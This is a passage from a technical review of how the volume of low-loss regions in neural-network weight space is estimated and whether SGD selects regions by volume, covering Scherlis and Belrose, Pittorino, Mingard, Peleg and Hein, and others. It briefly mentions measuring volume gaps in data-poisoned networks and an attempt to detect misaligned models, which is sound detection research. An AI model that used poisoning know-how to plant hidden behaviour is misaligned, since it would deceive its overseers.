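In this example, estimates from a thousand random directions would agree fairly well, but the resulting volume would be wrong by 850 orders of magnitude. A formula by Scherlis and Belrose for how much 1/r² varies between directions implies that the individual estimates have a standard deviation of only about 10 orders of magnitude. (Their appendix then gives a variance for the log volume that is too large by a factor of n.) Correcting for this spread as if the logarithms were normally distributed would recover only 108 of those 850 orders. In real networks the estimates vary much more, over thousands or millions of orders of magnitude, because a few very steep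 directions can dominate the sum and their share of a random direction varies a lot.

Large overestimates are extremely unlikely because the estimate is never negative and is correct on average. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m or more is at most 10^−m. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat the result as a very safe lower limit. For the same reason, if two unbiased estimates of the same region's volume differ greatly, the larger one is almost certainly better.

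### Comparing two networks

An error of 850 orders of magnitude would be harmless if it were the same for every network. Fan and colleagues defend the procedure with a similar argument, that numerical errors do not matter when they are smaller than the differences between minima. Their trends stayed the same with 50 directions instead of 500, and with a loss threshold ten times lower. On the swiss roll, however, the choice of threshold could change which minimum appeared larger.

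These checks address noise, but not an error that nearly all directions share. For example, if A is the ellipsoid above and B is an ellipsoid whose 1,000 semi-axes all equal 0.02, the typical radius is 0.014 for A and 0.02 for B. The estimator therefore makes B larger by about 150 orders of magnitude, although A is actually larger by 699 orders of magnitude.

The reversal happens because typical directions depend on the wrong summary of the curvatures. With Rᵢ² = 2ε/λᵢ, the typical radius satisfies

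r² ≈ 2εn / tr(H).

As long as the loss is close to quadratic and no sampled direction is exceptionally flat, the procedure ranks networks by the trace of the Hessian, regardless of the determinant. The gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude that Huang and colleagues found between ordinary and poisoned networks is therefore good evidence of a difference in average curvature, but weaker evidence of a difference in volume.

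Raising the radius to the n-th power also magnifies rounding errors. For a network the size of Fan and colleagues' MNIST classifier, with about 235,000 weights, a 2% error in the radius changes the volume by some 2,000 orders of magnitude. They evaluated the loss at about 100 points along each direction, and they suspect that this coarse spacing is why some networks trained from different seeds had identical volumes.

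### Sampling the flat directions more often

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the bias with *importance sampling*, which here means sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the oversampling. They multiply each random unit vector u by a *preconditioner* matrix P, which stretches flat directions and shrinks steep ones. They measure the distance r along v = Pu and average rⁿ/|v|ⁿ instead of rⁿ. This is equivalent to using the original estimator in coordinates where the region is rounder. P has determinant 1, so the change of coordinates preserves volume.

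In the example with 1,000 dimensions, P could multiply the 500 long axes by 10 and the 500 short ones by 0.1. Every direction then gives r/|v| = 0.1, so a single sample gives the exact volume.

For a quadratic loss, the ideal preconditioner P is proportional to H^(−1/2), which nobody can compute for a large network. But the Adam optimizer already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient (its second moment). Weights with high curvature tend to have large squared gradients, so Scherlis and Belrose use these averages in place of the diagonal of H. A diagonal preconditioner can stretch the region only along the weight axes, so it does not help with a valley whose direction combines many weights.

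They also add a small constant that limits how far P can stretch any direction, and tune it to give the largest estimate. Markov's inequality justifies choosing the largest estimate for a single network. When two networks are compared, the preconditioner might suit one better than the other, so they also report estimates made without it.

### Infinite directions and the choice of threshold

Some directions have no edge at all. In the digit images that Scherlis and Belrose used to evaluate their smallest network, several pixels are never used, so the weights attached to them can take any value. To keep the volume finite, they measure it under the Gaussian prior, replacing rⁿ with an integral of the prior density ρ along the ray,

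∫₀^r(u) ρ(θ + tu) tⁿ⁻¹ dt,

where θ stands for the trained weights. The average over directions, multiplied by the surface area of the unit sphere, is the region's volume under the prior.

Setting the threshold on KL divergence instead of loss has practical advantages. The divergence is zero at the trained weights, so these weights are at the bottom of their region even in the middle of training. Computing the divergence also requires no labels. Scherlis and Belrose expect the resulting regions to be more compact and easier to measure along straight lines.

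The drawback is that such a region is less closely connected to the volume hypothesis, because it contains only networks that act like the trained one on the chosen inputs. For Pythia 31M, those inputs were 20 text passages totaling 10,926 tokens.

### Measurements on Pythia and ConvNeXt

The estimate for Pythia 31M, about one in 10^360,000,000, comes to nearly 12 decimal digits, or 39 bits, for each of about 31 million weights. That is more than the 32 bits per weight an ordinary file uses to store the same network. Part of the excess may come from the prior, since a weight five standard deviations from the prior's mean adds 18 bits, and part may come from the estimator's bias. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

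Changes in estimated volume during training are more informative than its absolute value. Pythia's local volume dropped rapidly at first, then shrank smoothly at a roughly exponential rate. The preconditioned estimates were modestly larger than the plain ones throughout but followed a parallel curve. Under the description-length argument, volume should shrink as a network learns more from its data.

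The poisoned version of ConvNeXt, the image classifier with 3.4 million weights, had the smaller final volume with or without the preconditioner. Scherlis and Belrose also measured the regions on correctly labelled training images, where the two networks behave alike, and could still tell them apart. But such comparisons can be fragile. In the estimates without the preconditioner, a single direction out of 1,000 dominated the ordinary network's average and raised it almost to the level of the preconditioned estimates.

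Scherlis and Belrose could compute the full Hessian of a small network with 4,810 weights and use it as a preconditioner. It gave about the same volume as no preconditioner, even though it should be the best possible choice for an ellipsoid. The Hessian's diagonal and Adam's second moments gave much larger volumes. These results surprised Scherlis and Belrose, who suggest that the flattest directions near the trained weights may be slightly misaligned with the directions in which the region extends furthest.

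One possible reason is that the Hessian does not distinguish between directions that have no curvature at the centre. A weight attached to an unused pixel can change by any amount without affecting the loss, but along some combinations of many weights, the loss may be flat at the centre and rise steeply further out. The diagonal stretches the first kind of direction but mostly not the second, because the individual weights in the combination usually have some curvature of their own.

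EleutherAI later tried using local volume to detect misaligned models and unusual inputs. Other methods did better, and the group has no current plans to continue this research.

### Nearly all the volume is at the edge

In high dimensions, most of a region's volume lies far from its centre, so the centre is a poor guide to it. In n dimensions, the part of a ball within 99% of its radius holds 0.99ⁿ of the volume, which is about 4 × 10⁻⁵ when n is 1,000. With ConvNeXt's 3.4 million weights, even the part within 99.999% of the radius holds only about 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume. The same fractions apply to an ellipsoid, because stretching a ball multiplies the volume of every part by the same factor.

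If the loss is quadratic, a network 99% of the way to the edge has a loss of 98% of the threshold. Almost every network in a low-loss region therefore has a loss just below the threshold. Huang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1, so the "volume around a perfect network" consists almost entirely of networks with a loss of about 0.1.

Curvature at the centre of a basin determines its volume only if the loss stays quadratic out to the basin's edge. For Pythia, the KL divergence seems to grow quadratically along typical rays from the centre. But when a basin's axes are very unequal, most of its volume lies along exceptionally flat directions that typical rays miss. Higher-order terms matter most in those directions because the quadratic term is so small there.

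### Straight lines miss curved valleys

Even a perfect average over directions would count only the points that a straight line from the trained weights can reach without crossing the threshold, a set called a *star domain*. If a low-loss valley bends, the estimator omits the part beyond the bend.

Fan and colleagues give an example with two weights, x and y, whose product should be 1. Suppose the loss is acceptable when the product is between 0.8 and 1.2. The acceptable region is then a curved strip along the hyperbola xy = 1, and its area is infinite. The part visible from the point x = y = 1, meaning the part that straight lines from that point reach without leaving the strip, has an area of about 0.68.

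The visible area is the same from every point on the hyperbola, so multiplying one weight and dividing the other by the same number does not change it in this example. Fan and colleagues suggest that volume may be less affected by the rescaling problem than other measures of flatness, but note that the result may not extend to more dimensions. It does not extend to layers of unequal size, because multiplying n₁ weights by a and dividing n₂ weights by a changes the visible volume by a factor of a^(n₁−n₂). In the example, this factor is 1 because each "layer" has one weight.

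In most of their experiments, they therefore scale each random step to the size of the weights it perturbs. Without this adjustment, the trends on MNIST were the same but more variable.

### Where a region ends

Many minima found by separate training runs are connected, so a loss threshold alone may not separate them. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds and searched for low-loss paths between them. The loss along these paths was often lower than at the ends. The low-loss region around one network can therefore contain the others, so anyone who reports the volume of a single minimum has to decide where it ends. Pakman and colleagues avoid this decision by using Wang–Landau sampling to count weight settings over the whole space.

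A natural boundary between minima may still exist. Di Carlo and colleagues found that the curvatures rose sharply away from both ends of a path between minima, across all of the spectrum they could estimate. If a million curvatures each rise by 1%, the cross-section of the valley shrinks by more than 2,000 orders of magnitude. The passages between minima may therefore hold so little volume that it hardly matters which minimum they are assigned to. This reasoning applies only to the paths the search found, and wider ones may exist.

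Measuring from the centre can fail completely for basins of attraction. Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with tentacles*, describe high-dimensional basins shaped like an octopus, with long arms that reach throughout the space. Groisman (2026), in *The tentacles landscape*, proves that basins have this shape for a ring of oscillators that each adjust their rhythm to their two neighbours. As the ring grows, the share of a basin's volume that lies near its resting state shrinks towards zero.

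According to Groisman's formulas, the largest basin for 1,000 oscillators contains about 4% of all starting states. A random ray from the resting state first leaves this basin about a third of the way to a typical point in it. Further out, the ray re-enters and leaves the basin repeatedly, so a procedure that stops at the first exit misses the later segments inside the basin. In a similar oscillator model, earlier researchers sampled only near the resting states and got the wrong law for how basin sizes vary.

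Scherlis and Belrose propose a test that would measure the set of starting weights that lead to a given trained behaviour. These theorems are not about neural networks, but if that set has tentacles too, rays from one starting point would miss most of it.

### Local entropy

*Local entropy* counts good networks within a given distance of a trained network, even if no straight low-loss path connects them to it. In *Entropic Gradient Descent Algorithms and Wide Flat Minima*, Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2021) measure the fraction of weight settings within that distance whose training error is no higher than the trained network's. The local entropy is the logarithm of this fraction divided by the number of weights. It is zero if every setting within the distance qualifies, and it falls as good settings become rarer. The chosen distance sets the boundary of the region, and computing local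 entropy at a range of distances gives a profile instead of a single number.

They contrast local entropy with *local energy*, the average rise in training error when random noise disturbs the weights. Local energy depends on typical directions, as the plain radial estimate does in practice, while local entropy depends on the best ones. In networks with one hidden layer, where they could compute both, the two measures correlated strongly with each other and with generalization. This is some evidence that measurements along typical directions often rank networks in the same order as volume does, although nothing guarantees it. Computing local entropy efficiently for general architectures remained an open problem.

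Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, estimated a softer version for networks with about 2,500 weights. Every network at distance r from the trained one counts in proportion to exp(−100·L), where L is the training loss plus a small penalty on large weights. They start with hundreds of random directions and increase the influence of the loss in small steps. At each step, they copy directions with low loss, discard those with high loss, and shift the remaining ones slightly at random. This moves the search towards the rare low-loss directions instead of relying on chance to find them. For a perceptron, a classifier with a single layer of weights, the estimates approached the theoretical curve as the number of weights grew from 40 to 320.

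They then varied how much the two classes were mixed among neighbouring examples, first with artificial points in a square and then with MNIST digits. The more mixed the labels, the more steeply the local entropy fell close to the trained network. Further out, the slopes became similar for all the artificial data sets. On MNIST with random labels, the local entropy rose again at intermediate distances.

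These profiles are hard to reconcile with a quadratic loss. If the curvatures at the centre described the whole neighbourhood, the rate at which local entropy falls per unit of r² could never increase with distance, because the loss along each direction would rise in proportion to r² and the flattest directions would increasingly determine the local entropy. In the experiments, this rate first increased and then decreased. The trained networks were not exactly at minima, which could distort the profile, so Bae and Jeong ran a separate check on the MNIST networks that cancels the slope at the centre. The loss still rose earlier and much more under random labels.

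Because the weighting is soft, these numbers are a limited measure of volume. A two-class network that gives both labels equal probability has a loss of log 2, so it still gets about 10⁻³⁰ of the weight of a perfect network. Where perfect networks are rarer than that, poorly fitting networks can dominate the average. For the most mixed artificial data, the networks that counted at r = 1 classified only about 60% of the training examples correctly. The measure therefore could not detect a gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude between an ordinary network and a poisoned one. The observed increase is still evidence against a fixed quadratic shape, because a quadratic loss would rule it out however strongly the loss was weighted.

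## Whether training selects regions in proportion to volume

Volume, even if measured exactly, helps explain generalization only if training ends in larger regions more often. One training method provably does this if it runs long enough. Ordinary SGD resembles that method, but researchers disagree about how closely.

### Gradient descent with added noise

*Langevin dynamics* is gradient descent with random noise added at every step. Welling and Teh adapted it to small batches of data in 2011. Let U(θ) = N·L(θ) − log p(θ), which is the negative log posterior up to a constant. Each step is

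θ ← θ − (η/2)∇U(θ) + √η·ξ,

where ξ is Gaussian noise, as in the sampler that estimates learning coefficients, but without that sampler's spring.

The case of a single weight with probability density q shows why the method samples the posterior. The gradient moves probability at a rate of −½U′q, and the noise spreads it from high density to low at a rate of −½q′. The two flows cancel when q′ = −U′q, so q is proportional to exp(−U), the posterior. This result is exact only for very small steps. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) notes that a fixed step size leads to a distribution that differs somewhat from the posterior.

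Even tiny noise can change how often training ends up in each valley. Suppose one weight starts anywhere between −1 and 1 with equal probability, and the loss has two equally deep valleys, one on each side of zero, with curvatures of 1 and 100. Without noise, the weight rolls into whichever valley it starts above, so each valley gets half of the runs. With a little noise and unlimited time, the weight crosses between the valleys repeatedly and spends ten times as long in the flatter one because it is ten times as wide. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes this as a question of which limit comes first, since removing the noise and then waiting forever can give a different answer from waiting forever and then removing the noise. Real training runs for a finite time, and the time needed to cross a ridge grows exponentially with the ridge's height relative to the noise.

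### The noise in SGD

SGD's noise is too uneven for exact posterior sampling, and tends to be strongest where the loss is steepest (*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, 2026). SGD can also get stuck along degenerate directions, unlike a Bayesian learner, according to *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026).

If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, the extra noise in a steep direction exactly offsets the stronger pull of the gradient. The weights then spread equally in all directions, unlike in a posterior.

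The noise also disappears if a network fits every example perfectly, because the gradient of every batch is then zero. SGD stops moving, while Langevin dynamics would keep exploring. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that randomly changing the labels during training maintains the noise.

SGD's noise does push networks towards flatter places. Di Carlo and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a valley whose floor runs along y and whose loss is ½g(y)x², so g(y) is the curvature across the valley at y. Noise of temperature T keeps x moving from side to side, with a mean square of T/g(y). Averaged over this motion, the loss pushes y with a force of −½T·g′(y)/g(y), towards smaller curvature. In the long run, the chance of being at y is proportional to 1/√g(y), which is the volume rule, because the valley's width is also proportional to 1/√g(y). (Their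 own formula gives 1/g(y) because it omits a factor of ½.)

This agreement depends on the noise being equally strong in both directions. Suppose instead that the noise across the valley has temperature c·g(y), while the noise along it has a constant temperature T′. The mean square of x is then c everywhere, and the chance of being at y is proportional to exp(−c·g(y)/2T′). If c is ten times T′, a place with curvature 1 is about three million times as likely as a place with curvature 4, whereas under the volume rule it would be twice as likely. Noise whose temperature is proportional to the curvature can therefore favour flat regions far more than in proportion to their volume.

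Di Carlo and colleagues tested the push toward flatter regions by placing image classifiers partway along low-loss paths between trained networks and letting SGD move them only along the path. The networks drifted back to the nearest end, where the curvature was lower, even though the loss rose slightly on the way. Smaller batches and larger learning rates sped up the drift. This is direct evidence that training responds to volume locally. But the same push keeps a network near the minimum it first reached, which prevents the repeated crossings that Langevin dynamics needs to divide its time between distant regions in proportion to their volume.

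### Unfair within a valley, possibly fair between valleys

In the quadratic example of Scherlis and Belrose, gradient descent without noise shrinks the starting weights by exp(−Ht), which is too much in steep directions for a posterior. If the weights start as a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, their log density at time t is, up to a constant,

−½ θᵀ exp(2Ht) θ.

A posterior density depends only on the loss and the prior. With curvatures of 1 and 4, the points (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.1) both have a loss of 0.02 and almost the same prior density, so a posterior would make them almost equally likely. At t = 1, however, the log density of the trained weights is lower than at the centre by ½e² × 0.04 = 0.15 at the first point and by ½e⁸ × 0.01 = 14.9 at the second. The first point is therefore about 2.6 million times as likely as the second.

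However, this doesn't change the valley's total probability, which is still the prior probability of its basin of attraction. Training could select valleys in proportion to their volume if the size of each basin were proportional to the size of its low-loss region. The two-valley example shows that this need not hold, since each basin contains half of the starting points even though one valley is ten times as wide as the other.

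In a linear model with more weights than examples, gradient descent selects regions exactly in proportion to their volume under the prior. The loss has no curvature in some directions, so training leaves the weights at their random starting values in those directions, while the data completely determine the weights in the others. The trained weights are therefore an exact sample from the prior restricted to weights that fit the data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues credit this result to earlier work by Matthews and colleagues.

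### Counting the functions that training finds

Mingard and colleagues tested whether training nonlinear networks selects functions in proportion to their volume by comparing how often SGD and Bayesian sampling each arrive at a given function. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned from 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. They defined a function by the labels it gives to 100 test images, so 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions are compatible with the training data. They trained a million networks from random starting weights, stopped each as soon as it made no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared. This frequency estimates the size of the function's basin of attraction.

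The Bayesian probability of a function is its share of the prior volume that fits the data. Drawing random weights until some fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so they replaced the network with its infinitely wide limit, a Gaussian process, and treated the labels as the numbers −1 and 1 with Gaussian noise. They then drew a million samples from the posterior, which has an exact formula under these two approximations. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, no exact formula exists, so they estimated the probabilities with a further approximation, expectation propagation.

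The two distributions matched closely. The samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each distribution, and their probabilities under the two methods usually agreed within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. The correlation also held for several other optimizers, for convolutional networks on images of clothing, and for a network that classified film reviews, though it was looser where the comparison required expectation propagation.

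The match between SGD and Bayesian sampling is less surprising than it seems given 10³⁰ possible functions. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so multiplying the per-image error rates gives a good estimate of a function's probability. If SGD and Bayesian sampling tend to misclassify the same images, their probabilities for functions will largely agree. The experiment also cannot test whether the two methods agree on individual functions that generalize badly, because neither produces them often enough to count.

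The agreement between SGD and Bayesian sampling broke down when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels. On 50 test images, the functions found by both methods still made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the probability under SGD. SGD's average error was 13.4%, compared with 5.80% for the Bayesian samples. Mingard and colleagues' explanation is that with clean labels, some functions have so much more volume than others that the optimizer's own biases hardly matter, while random labels make the volumes more equal and so give those biases more influence.

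This explanation fits the weaker version of the volume hypothesis, in which volume only has to outweigh the optimizer's biases. Those biases were visible even with clean labels. When training used the Adam optimizer and cross-entropy loss, test error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.67% with batches of 512, although the volumes were the same.

Mingard and colleagues suggest that SGD need not reach equilibrium to select regions in proportion to their volume. They draw an analogy with evolution, where random mutation tends to discover common molecular shapes first because more genetic sequences produce them. The analogy suits their experiment because they stopped training when the network first reached perfect training accuracy, long before any equilibrium.

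### What gradient descent prefers in solvable models

Researchers who credit the optimizer point to models where one can work out which solution gradient descent will reach. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that in logistic regression on classes that a line can separate, gradient descent converges to the separating line with the largest margin.

This solution can make a prediction that only a minority of the volume shares. Consider a classifier that labels a point x as positive when w·x is above zero, and that must label (1, 0) as positive and (0, −1/3) as negative. Any w with two positive components works, so the possible directions span 90 degrees. Guess and check with a Gaussian prior samples these directions uniformly. A new point at (2, −1) is positive if the second component of w is less than twice the first, which is true for about 70% of the directions. The largest margin, however,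 requires a second component three times the first. Gradient descent therefore ends up labelling the new point as negative from every start, although only about 30% of the directions do.

Two-layer linear networks tend to learn low-rank matrices, which are built from few independent components. Suppose two weights both equal u, which starts tiny, and their product has to reach a target s. Under squared loss, u grows at rate u(s − u²), so the product initially grows as exp(2st). If the product starts at one millionth, a component with s = 2 appears at about t = 3.5, while one with s = 0.2 takes about ten times as long. If the data leave part of the matrix undetermined, training may fit the data before the weaker components have grown.

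These examples show that gradient descent does not always sample regions in proportion to their volume, but they don't refute the weaker version of the hypothesis, because an optimizer's bias can easily outweigh a volume ratio of 70 to 30. In large networks, volumes may differ by thousands of orders of magnitude, and the solvable models do not show whether an optimizer's bias can grow as large.

### SGD as diffusion through a porous landscape

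Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, propose a correction to the posterior that takes account of where SGD can go. A particle in open water drifts a distance proportional to √t in time t. In porous rock, dead ends slow it down. Late in training, network weights also spread more slowly than √t, so the paper models the low-loss region as a porous medium with a fractal structure. The distance travelled is proportional to

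t^(d_s/2λ),

where λ is the learning coefficient and d_s is the *spectral dimension*, which describes how quickly SGD spreads into the low-loss volume nearby. Within a region where λ is constant, the long-run density is proportional to exp(−L(θ)/D). The diffusion coefficient D depends on λ, d_s and a chosen length scale. SGD thus samples a posterior whose temperature varies with how freely the weights can move, and it rarely visits places that it cannot easily reach.

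To test this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker used SGD to train many small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the SGD solutions with its share of Langevin samples. One cluster had a larger share of the SGD solutions than of the Langevin samples. After the correction, the two distributions were almost identical, with a KL divergence of 0.009. But they had chosen the length scale to make the theory fit the SGD results, so the close match is weak evidence for the theory.

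Their other main test is even weaker. The theory predicts that d_s never exceeds λ, and their measurements agree. But they calculated d_s by multiplying the observed exponent by 2λ, so the prediction only means that the exponent is at most ½, or that the weights spread no faster than √t. The slow spreading itself is well supported and is a reason to doubt that SGD has time to equalize its visits between regions.

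### Grokking as slow relaxation

In *grokking*, a network memorizes its training data, performs badly on new examples for a long time, and then quickly becomes almost perfect on them. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compare the memorizing phase to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to settle into their preferred arrangement. On this account, training lowers the loss so quickly that the network gets stuck in a low-volume state, then drifts slowly towards the high-volume states that generalize.

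They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models, on half of all sums modulo 67. They then estimated the volume of weight space for every combination of training loss and test accuracy, using a form of Wang–Landau sampling that steers away from combinations it has visited often. At low training loss, the test accuracy with the most volume was far higher than that of networks trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay. The same was true for a harder rule, x² + y. For a third rule, which the trained networks failed to learn, the states with the most volume did not generalize either.

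These results contradict fair sampling during the long memorizing phase, since training stays at solutions with much less volume than others of equal loss. They also help explain why Fan and colleagues found that, in modular arithmetic, the region around a single network shrank as it learned to generalize. Generalizing solutions can have more volume in total, as they did here, even when the region around a single network is smaller.

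Whether volume drives the late improvement is less certain. Weight decay can produce the same delay without random search, by slowly moving a network that already fits its data towards solutions with smaller weights. When Zhang, Shang and colleagues held the overall size of the weights fixed, grokking largely disappeared, and AdamW's path came close to the maximum-volume curve. They also built an optimizer, WanD, that adds noise and explores a wide range of training losses. Networks trained with WanD generalized in about 2,000 steps, similar to AdamW, with almost no delay and while their weights grew. Generalization therefore does not require the weights to shrink, but shrinking weights may still end the delay under AdamW. WanD is also unstable, and they tested it only on arithmetic.

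They found no drop in volume between the memorizing and generalizing states, and concluded that no barrier separates them. But their map describes each network only by its training loss and test accuracy, so two networks can be close together on the map and still be hard to reach from each other in weight space.

### Forgetting after perfect generalization

Networks with equal losses and test scores can come from very different parts of weight space. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (*The Grokked Illusion*, July 2026) compared a network trained with AdamW on sums modulo 67 with one drawn from the high-volume states by Wang–Landau sampling. Both had about 215,000 weights of the same overall size, and both scored 100% on the test set. They then trained each network on its original data plus 500 new examples until it had memorized nearly everything, and retested it on the original task.

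| New examples | AdamW network, old task | High-volume network, old task |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | about 75% | about 95% |
| x² + y modulo 37 | about 84% | above 98% |
| x + y modulo 37 | about 97% | about 100% |

According to the abstract, the AdamW network's final accuracy was below 75% with random labels. Both networks still fit the original training data, so only generalization got worse. Zhang, Chan and colleagues argue that the high-volume network sits in a wider region and can move further without losing what it has learned. Its weights did move further in most layers.

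They repeated the second stage of training with ten random seeds but used only one starting network of each kind, so the gap might partly reflect quirks of those two networks. The high-volume network also started with a higher training loss, about 0.37 compared with 0.14 for the other.

The networks differ more tellingly in the *effective rank* of their weight matrices, which measures how many independent directions a matrix uses substantially. The matrix that computes the transformer's attention queries had an effective rank of 2.2 in the AdamW network and 96.8 in the high-volume one. A matrix of the same size filled with independent random numbers has an effective rank of about 103. Most of these weights in the high-volume network therefore seem to have stayed nearly random, which may have given it spare capacity for the new examples.

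The low rank under AdamW is hard to reconcile with sampling by volume. The high-volume network had the higher rank, whereas Huh and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that deep networks prefer low-rank solutions because they have more volume. Weight decay, which shrinks weights that the task does not need, may partly explain the low rank under AdamW. AdamW reached a network that was very atypical of those that fit the data, although it was indistinguishable from a typical one on the original test set.

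## Experiments with randomly drawn networks that fit the data

If volume explains generalization, randomly drawn weights that fit the training data should predict new data about as well as weights trained by gradient descent.

### Guess and check

The simplest way to sample weights that fit the data is guess and check, which draws networks at random from the prior and keeps only those that make no training errors. Each network kept is an exact sample from the prior restricted to weights that fit the data. The fraction of draws kept estimates the total prior volume of these weights.

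The number of random networks that must be drawn to find one that fits the data grows exponentially with the number of examples. With two classes, flipping a coin for each example would get all 16 labels right about once in 65,000 attempts and all 32 right about once in 4 billion. With ten classes, guessing 30 labels correctly would take about 10³⁰ attempts. Random networks can do worse than chance on a handful of examples, because many of them give every image the same label, but they can do far better on larger sets. Peleg and Hein mostly stopped at 32 images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10, but they reached 128 images on the easy task of telling zeros from sevens. Coin flips would need about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts for that, so random networks must produce the correct labelling far more often than chance, which shows that they are strongly biased toward some labellings before any training.

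### The first comparison with SGD

Chiang et al. used guess and check, an optimizer with none of the properties usually credited to SGD. They drew every weight of a LeNet uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept the networks that fit a training set of 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The LeNet had more than 10,000 weights, enough to fit the training images while misclassifying 10,000 test examples. The guessed networks still predicted much better than linear models and about as well as networks trained with SGD.

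The last result depends on how one compares guessed and trained networks. Larger weights can lower the loss without changing any prediction, so Chiang et al. divided each layer by its norm before computing the loss. They then compared the two groups only within narrow ranges of this normalized loss. They acknowledge in their slides that SGD would otherwise do "much much better", because most guessed networks have high normalized losses. This is a large concession, because the volume hypothesis is about the typical network that fits the data.

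For larger training sets and more classes, two gradient-free searches replaced guess and check. One changes a single weight at a time, and the other tries random changes to the best network so far. The networks they found generalized about as well as those trained with SGD. But a search that improves a network step by step does not sample evenly from the weights that fit the data, and the slides say that these experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

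### A better start for SGD

Peleg and Hein argue that the original comparison put SGD at a disadvantage. They produced 2,000 LeNets that fitted the same eight zeros and eight sevens, and tested them on about 2,000 other images of these digits. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy and guess and check 82.8%. With Kaiming initialization, a standard method that gives smaller starting weights to units with more inputs, SGD averaged 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same.

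Multiplying a layer of a ReLU network by a positive number leaves its classifications unchanged, so the scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, but it greatly affects SGD. By the usual formula for Kaiming weights, a LeNet's initial outputs are roughly a thousand times larger with weights drawn from the range −1 to 1 than with Kaiming weights. If the score for the correct label exceeds the other by 20, the example contributes about two billionths as much to the gradient as a badly misclassified one. SGD therefore almost stops once the network gets all 16 images right, which leaves the boundary between the classes close to some of them.

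Peleg and Hein also started SGD from 500 networks found by guess and check. These networks already made no training errors, but further training improved nearly all of them and raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. SGD thus moved from typical networks that fit the data to unusually good ones. This is strong evidence that volume alone does not account for what training achieves, at least with so little data.

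This result is weaker evidence against a role for volume. Guessing between two digits gives 50% accuracy, and the random networks got about 70% of the way from there to SGD's accuracy using only 16 labelled images. Something in the architecture makes typical networks that fit the data generalize reasonably well, and SGD finds better ones. But the random networks still made between four and five times as many errors as SGD's, which is a large difference in practice.

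### Width and depth

Widening a network gives it many more ways to fit the same data. To test whether this helps SGD or guess and check, Peleg and Hein varied the width of a LeNet, from 269 to 43,746 weights, and repeated the experiment with a fully connected network and a small ResNet. SGD's accuracy improved with width. The accuracy of guess and check hardly changed, apart from a small improvement for narrow LeNets on CIFAR-10. The share of random draws that fitted the data also hardly changed. They conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD.

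Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helps guess and check too. Peleg and Hein attribute the disagreement to how the loss was normalized. A layer that passes 100 numbers through unchanged has a norm of 10, and one that passes 4 numbers through unchanged has a norm of 2, though neither stretches its input. Dividing by the norm therefore makes the scores of wide networks look too small. At the same normalized loss, a wide network can have its class boundary further from the training images than a narrow one. Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how fast the output can change with the input. Within a fixed range of this loss, guessed networks got worse with width, the opposite of the original finding. They base their own conclusion on test accuracy, which doesn't require choosing a normalization.

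Depth had a different effect, with deeper networks doing worse under guess and check and fitting the data less often. Peleg and Hein tested this by starting with a five-layer LeNet of 4,753 weights and repeatedly removing the largest layer, until two layers and 198 weights remained. SGD also did worse with depth or stayed the same, so they attribute the harm to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful with more data. For simplified networks, theorists have proved that random solutions can get worse with width and better with depth.

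### Counting networks by their scores

With larger training sets, networks that fit the data are too rare to find by guessing. Physicists face a similar problem when they count the states of a material at each energy. The *Wang–Landau algorithm*, published in 2001, solves that problem with a self-correcting random walk.

Suppose a million weight settings score 70% on the test set and a thousand score 80%. An ordinary random walk would spend about a thousand times as long at 70%. If the walk always accepts moves from 70% to 80% but accepts only one in a thousand moves back, it spends equal time at both scores. This acceptance rate is the ratio of the two counts. The ratio is unknown at the start, so the algorithm adjusts the rate as it runs.

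Pakman and colleagues apply it to networks with weights of +1 or −1, updating an estimate of g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q:

1. Start from some setting of the weights, with g equal to 1 everywhere.
2. Flip a few random weights and compute the new scores, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise, keep the old weights.
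4. Multiply g at the current scores by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718, and record the visit.
5. When every pair of scores has had at least about 80% of the average number of visits, clear the record, replace f with its square root and continue.

Each visit raises g at the current scores, which pushes the walk towards combinations it has visited less often. The corrections to g become finer as f approaches 1. Pakman and colleagues stop after 17 reductions, when log f has fallen from 1 to about 0.000008. By then, the ratios between the values of g should be accurate, though the absolute counts remain unknown. At A = 100%, the test accuracy with the largest g is the most probable one for a randomly drawn network that fits the data.

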